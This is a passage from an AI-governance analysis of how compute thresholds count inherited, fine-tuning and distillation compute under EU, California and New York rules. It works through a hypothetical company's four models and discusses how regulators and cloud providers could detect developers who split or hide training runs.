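None of these checks covers a data centre that the developer hasn't declared. The developer could not copy a secret model's weights into a fully verified run, but could use the secret model privately or as a teacher for the verified one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violating an agreement takes less compute, the search for hidden facilities will be the first part of it to fail. They report that Epoch AI has located the facilities housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked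 only for large and visible ones. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day and 10²⁶ in about four months.

Baker and colleagues' other three methods rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these soon, because they need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Engineers who prepare a frontier run would normally know whether it loaded an old checkpoint, and some might also know about a secret parent model that no test of the weights could find.

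## Counting inherited compute instead of forbidding reuse

A regulator can stop developers from passing a limit in several runs without forbidding them to reuse weights. Cumulative accounting adds the compute of a model's ancestors to that of its own training run:

cumulative compute = compute of the model's own run + compute of every earlier run behind it

A limit that counts inherited compute caps the total compute behind any one model, as a from-scratch rule does when each run has a limit, but it wastes less compute. A developer with a model at 80% of the limit can use the remaining 20% to improve it, whereas a from-scratch rule would make the developer repeat the first 80%.

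The European Union and California already count inherited compute, and New York will from January 2027. Crossing their thresholds triggers duties rather than a ban. The rules work fairly well when a company builds on its own models, but they have gaps when it builds on another company's weights or when a student model learns from a much larger teacher.

### One company's compute record

Suppose a company has made four models:

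- It trained a base model from random weights with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Experiments and abandoned runs along the way took another 3 × 10²⁵.
- It fine-tuned one copy of the base model into an assistant with 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- It turned another copy into a reasoning model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning.
- It trained a smaller student from random weights with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, partly on text written by the reasoning model. Generating that text took 0.1 × 10²⁵.

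Each training run is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the runs that produced the reasoning model total 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule that applied the threshold to each run separately would not cover the model.

A from-scratch rule would allow the reasoning model only if the regulator treated it as part of the base model's project. Otherwise the company would have to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of 3 × 10²⁵, to give a new model the same amount of training.

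### The European count

The AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally include in this total "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

The count includes the compute used to train any inherited weights, whether the developer started from them or merged them into the model. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that the public can't access, even data the developer threw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

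The Commission lets providers leave out several things:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that don't improve the model
- research that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the training of reward models
- the training of a teacher used in distillation

The company's record therefore lists the base model at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the assistant at 8.5 × 10²⁵, the reasoning model at 11 × 10²⁵ and the student at 2.1 × 10²⁵. All four are above the European threshold. If every figure were a fifth as large, the reasoning model, which served as the student's teacher, would still be above the threshold at 2.2 × 10²⁵, but the student would be below it at 0.42 × 10²⁵.

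The guidelines don't specifically mention the compute a teacher uses to calculate its probabilities for the student's training text. Under the general rule, this compute appears to count because it improves the student. Counting it would raise the student's total from 9 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter teacher.

The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and it counts every operation equally whatever the number format, unlike Dalrymple's proposal.

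Under this approach, further training by the company that did the large pre-training run also never creates a new model, even after release. It belongs to the same model's lifecycle. The base model, assistant and reasoning model would all be one model in law, and the company would have to keep assessing that model's risks throughout. This avoids the arbitrary line that a from-scratch rule needs between repairing a model and replacing it.

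### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute.

Suppose the company publishes its base model and a second company uses the weights to make the reasoning model. The second company adds 37.5% to the base model's compute, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission. If it makes only the assistant, it adds about 6% and takes on none of these duties.

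If the second company doesn't know how much compute the base model took and can't estimate it, it has to compare its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The assistant took 5 × 10²⁴, so the same modification now makes the second company a provider. Missing records make the test stricter for anyone who modifies a model whose training compute was far above the threshold.

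The one-third test can also leave a model without anyone responsible for its systemic risks. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a second company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 31%. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the first company didn't make the modification, and the second company's addition is below one-third. A third company could then add another 30% and also stay below one-third.

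The Commission could still act, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the test and says it may change its approach.

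### California, New York and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

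The assistant's total of 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations is below this threshold. The reasoning model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above it, so the company would have to publish a transparency report before releasing the model. If the company had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The student probably counts as only 2 × 10²⁵, because the rule doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data.

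SB 53 has a larger gap when one company builds on another's model. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose again that a second company makes the reasoning model from published weights. The result is a frontier model because the count includes the original run. But the second company used only 3 × 10²⁵ operations itself, and the first used 8 × 10²⁵. On a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish anything. A court might decide that the second company "used" the inherited compute too, but the wording is unclear.

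New York's RAISE Act will probably produce the same results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align the act with California's law, effective 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting those from both the original run and later work. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer in almost the same words as SB 53, so it has the same gap between companies.

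The federal rule, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (since revoked), was less clear. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The reasoning model would have been at 1.1 × 10²⁶ with fine-tuning and 8 × 10²⁵ without it, so it would have required a report only if fine-tuning counted.

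SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a fine-tuned model only if the original was already above 10²⁶ operations and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ more. The company's base model was below 10²⁶, so the bill would not have covered the reasoning model built on it. SB 53 closes that loophole by adding the compute from the original training to the compute from later modifications.

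### Counting more, or less

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting nearly all the compute a developer uses in a project, including compute for experiments, rejected versions of the model, data preparation and training a teacher model. They worry that developers would move work into whatever category a law left out.

For example, DeepSeek reported direct training costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. That figure left out the cost of developing its reasoning model R1, even though DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on R1's outputs.

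In the company's record, this method also counts the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for experiments and abandoned runs. The base model counts as 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the assistant as 11.5 × 10²⁵ and the reasoning model as 14 × 10²⁵. The student's total is 16.1 × 10²⁵ because it includes all the compute used in the project that produced its teacher.

Casper and colleagues exempt resources that other developers give away. They argue that it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and that anyone can already use it. If another company made the same student using a free copy of the reasoning model as the teacher, that student would count as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original student's total would be almost eight times as high, even though the two could have identical weights.

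That makes sense if the aim is to identify developers with large resources. It works badly as a limit on how much training a model may receive, because unrelated companies could take turns training the same open model. Casper and colleagues partly address this by treating formal partners as one developer and suggesting that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, for example, the last six months. They leave open how regulators should treat further training of an open model that has already passed a threshold.

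They would also exempt work that only reduces risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Under a hard limit, this would let a developer repair a model that had no compute allowance left. Much safety training also makes a model more useful, so the developer would have to justify the exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check.

They also suggest a separate threshold for cost. A company that buys answers from a rival's model may not know how much compute was used to generate them, but it knows what it paid. Text written by people takes no compute to produce but can still be expensive.

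The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, would count less compute. Casper and colleagues say it recommends counting only end-to-end training, leaving out abandoned branches and repeated calculations, and letting the method vary with the context. They think this would create loopholes. They are right about letting the method vary, because totals would then be hard to compare. The case for counting abandoned branches is less clear, because a failed run adds nothing to the weights of the model that replaces it. The European Commission also leaves out failed experiments. For a limit on the training that contributes to each model's weights, the narrower count seems more accurate.

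Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would add the teacher model's compute to the compute used to train a distilled student. The student would then count as about 13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This prevents a developer from leaving a large model's compute out of a smaller model's total, but it doesn't account for how much the student learned. A student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers would have the same amount added as one trained on billions.

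Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two other ways to treat a distilled model. A regulator could cover the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or could assume that reuse saves up to ten times the compute. Under the second method, the student's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as up to 20 × 10²⁵. The savings they cite range from about 2.5 times for the best distilled models in one study to 10–15 times for some models trained by reinforcement learning, so a single figure of ten would be too high for some students and too low for others.

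The table shows the totals in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming one company made all four models. Anything above 10 passes the American threshold.

| Counting method | Base model | Assistant | Reasoning model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| EU guidelines | 8 | 8.5 | 11 | 2.1 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 8 | 8.5 | 11 | 2 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 8 | 8 or 8.5 | 8 or 11 | 2 |
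| Pistillo and Villalobos | 8 | 8 | 11 | up to 20 |
| Aguirre | 8 | 8.5 | 11 | 13 |
| Casper and colleagues | 11 | 11.5 | 14 | 16.1 |

The methods mostly agree on inherited weights. They differ most on the student, with totals ranging from 2 to 20. A from-scratch rule wouldn't resolve that difference, because the student already starts from random weights.

### How much fine-tuning should count

In the table, Pistillo and Villalobos's method leaves out the assistant's fine-tuning. They recommend counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Multiple rounds count together, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work.

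They wanted to find the smallest amount of extra training that makes a measurable difference. Their calculation uses data from a study of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. The loss in those data had a standard deviation of about 1%, so they required a fall of about 2% to be 95% certain of a real improvement. They took the loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, which gives

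required compute ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Lowering the loss by 2% therefore takes 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. By the same formula, the European Commission's figure of one-third more compute would lower the loss by about 4%.

The 14.4% figure rests on the assumption that fine-tuning is more of the same pre-training, not on an experiment on fine-tuning. But developers usually fine-tune on carefully chosen data for a particular purpose.

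The calculation also seems to assume that all of the loss is removable. Loss formulas usually include a constant that no amount of training removes, like E in Barnett's formula, and the exponent applies only to the rest. If the removable part is a fifth of the loss, a 2% fall in the total is a 10% fall in that part, which takes about twice the original compute (0.9^(−1/0.15)). The same reasoning would then put the line near 100% instead of 15%.

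Other evidence suggests that 15% is too high. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a report that one training method greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right, OpenAI turned GPT-4o into a much stronger model using less than 10% of its pre-training compute. A rule with a 15% allowance would not have counted that training.

The allowance has a practical advantage because hardly any small company or university group would reach it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million, so 15% of that compute would cost about $15 million. But 15% is too uncertain to treat as the point where a model becomes more capable, and a hard limit should count all the compute.

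### Finding runs that a developer has split

A developer could evade any of these rules by leaving earlier runs out of its records. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers look for signs of such evasion. They consider three kinds of compute structuring: successive runs, parallel accounts that exchange updates, and training disguised as something else, such as a weather simulation or a chatbot answering customers.

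Their method depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can train frontier models.
2. Providers can record each job's size, speed and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
5. Developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

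The fourth assumption is the least secure, since it requires cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if the method made secret training take at least three years without making it impossible, because the model would be out of date by then.

The provider first sorts jobs by their total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It classifies a job as training if all three are high, and as possible training if only one or two are. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of about 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the provider can still see pieces of a larger run.

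The provider then adds up the compute used by all of a customer's jobs that might be training, over every time period. It also adds together parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total or the speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

Disguising a training job doesn't help the developer much. The developer can add fake network traffic or extra calculations, but can't remove the operations that training needs.

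The speed limit has to be low for this to work. Spread over three years, 10²⁶ operations come to about 10¹⁸ a second, roughly what 1,000 Nvidia H100s can do at full speed, so inspectors would have to look at any customer that continuously used more than that. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be about 11 H100s, and inspectors would have to look at a large share of business customers.

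The method can't detect whether one job inherited weights from another. Suppose the company in the example had never made its reasoning model. The compute for its base model, assistant and student would still total 10.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trigger an inspection, although no single model had received more than 8.5 × 10²⁵. The inspector would need the training records to find out which runs contributed to the same model.

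Seferis and Fist note that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a frontier model separately with almost no communication, because the parallel jobs would look unrelated. Some experiments have cut communication about 500-fold, but only with models of up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each. Even with that saving, a provider could easily notice a frontier run. A trillion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up 2 terabytes, so a site that sent a full copy every 500 updates would send 400 terabytes over 100,000 updates. Training the experts in a mixture of experts independently and combining them at the end would need much less communication, but nobody has shown that this works at the frontier.

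This whole argument is based on how training works. Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real cloud records, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training.

### Developers with their own data centres

Seferis and Fist address cases where the developer rents computers from a cloud provider, which can then act as an outside witness. A developer that owns its data centre has no such witness, and some companies, including Google, both train frontier models and run a cloud.

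A regulator could require these developers to keep the same records and check them against measurements of the data centre's power use or network traffic. But total compute would reveal little, because a site with 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. A large developer would cross a threshold of that size every month, whatever it was training.

For these developers, the regulator needs a record of which weights each training run started from. Signed checkpoints and rerunning parts of the training, which could enforce a from-scratch rule, would also work here. Seferis and Fist mention chips that certify what they are running, and cite an estimate that adding this to AI hardware would take two to four years. So at the largest companies, cumulative accounting needs about as much inspection as a from-scratch rule, and possibly more, because inspectors also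 have to check the earlier models from which the latest one inherited its weights.

### Gaps in the family tree

A company that has kept proper logs can account for the compute used to train its own models, but weights from elsewhere are harder to trace. A model on a public site may be a modified version of an already modified model, and the person who uploaded it may not have recorded how much training it received or where the earlier weights came from.

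Merging makes this worse. Suppose someone averages the weights of the assistant and the reasoning model from the example. Adding their totals gives 8.5 + 11 = 19.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this counts the base model twice. The right total is 8 + 0.5 + 3 = 11.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To avoid counting runs twice, the record has to list every run separately, with its compute and parents, rather than only a total for each model.

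Ancestry tests like those of Zhu and colleagues can confirm that two models are related, but not how much compute either of them took.

An inspector can still make a cautious estimate of an undocumented model's training compute. The inspector can count the parameters in the weights file, so the main unknown in the formula 6ND is D, the number of training tokens. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines include small language models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Assuming the same number of tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³), or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure may be far lower, but the estimate leaves out long reinforcement learning and the compute used to train any larger model from which this one was pruned. A developer who wanted a lower figure would have to produce evidence.

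Small errors in estimating each run's compute matter less than leaving out an ancestor model. If every run's estimate is within 30% of its true compute, so is the sum. If an ancestor is missing, the true total could be several times the estimate.

### What the total says about capability

Even a perfect record measures only how much training a model has received. Old compute may add less capability than the same amount of new compute, so a model updated yearly for many years could have a higher total than a newer, more capable one. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a newer model doesn't always need a bigger total.

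Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers, which counts of training compute don't include. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. A developer would rarely spend that much on ordinary use, but might on a few important problems.

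These weaknesses are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but not reasons to prefer a from-scratch rule to cumulative accounting. A from-scratch rule also needs a compute limit, and someone can run a model for longer whatever weights it started from. Under either approach, regulators can test capabilities directly and revise the thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

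### Where a clean start would simplify the record

When a model is trained from random weights, nobody has to trace inherited weights to count its compute. The record begins with that training run, and 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) estimates all the pre-training compute. Training from scratch would help most where models would otherwise have undocumented or merged ancestors, or have been updated many times by different companies.

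A regulator could get this benefit without forbidding reuse by letting each developer choose between documenting a model's full ancestry and training from scratch, which needs a shorter record. Undocumented weights would count at a high default value, like the 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a new model from those weights without better evidence, whereas a company with complete logs could keep improving its own models. Dalrymple's safe harbour gives developers a similar choice.

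The shorter record would still have to cover the training data. The student in the example started from random weights, but a regulator who wants to count its teacher's compute needs to know which model the teacher was, how much training it had received and how much of its output the student used. A developer could omit this information only by also avoiding model-written data, which few commercial developers could do.
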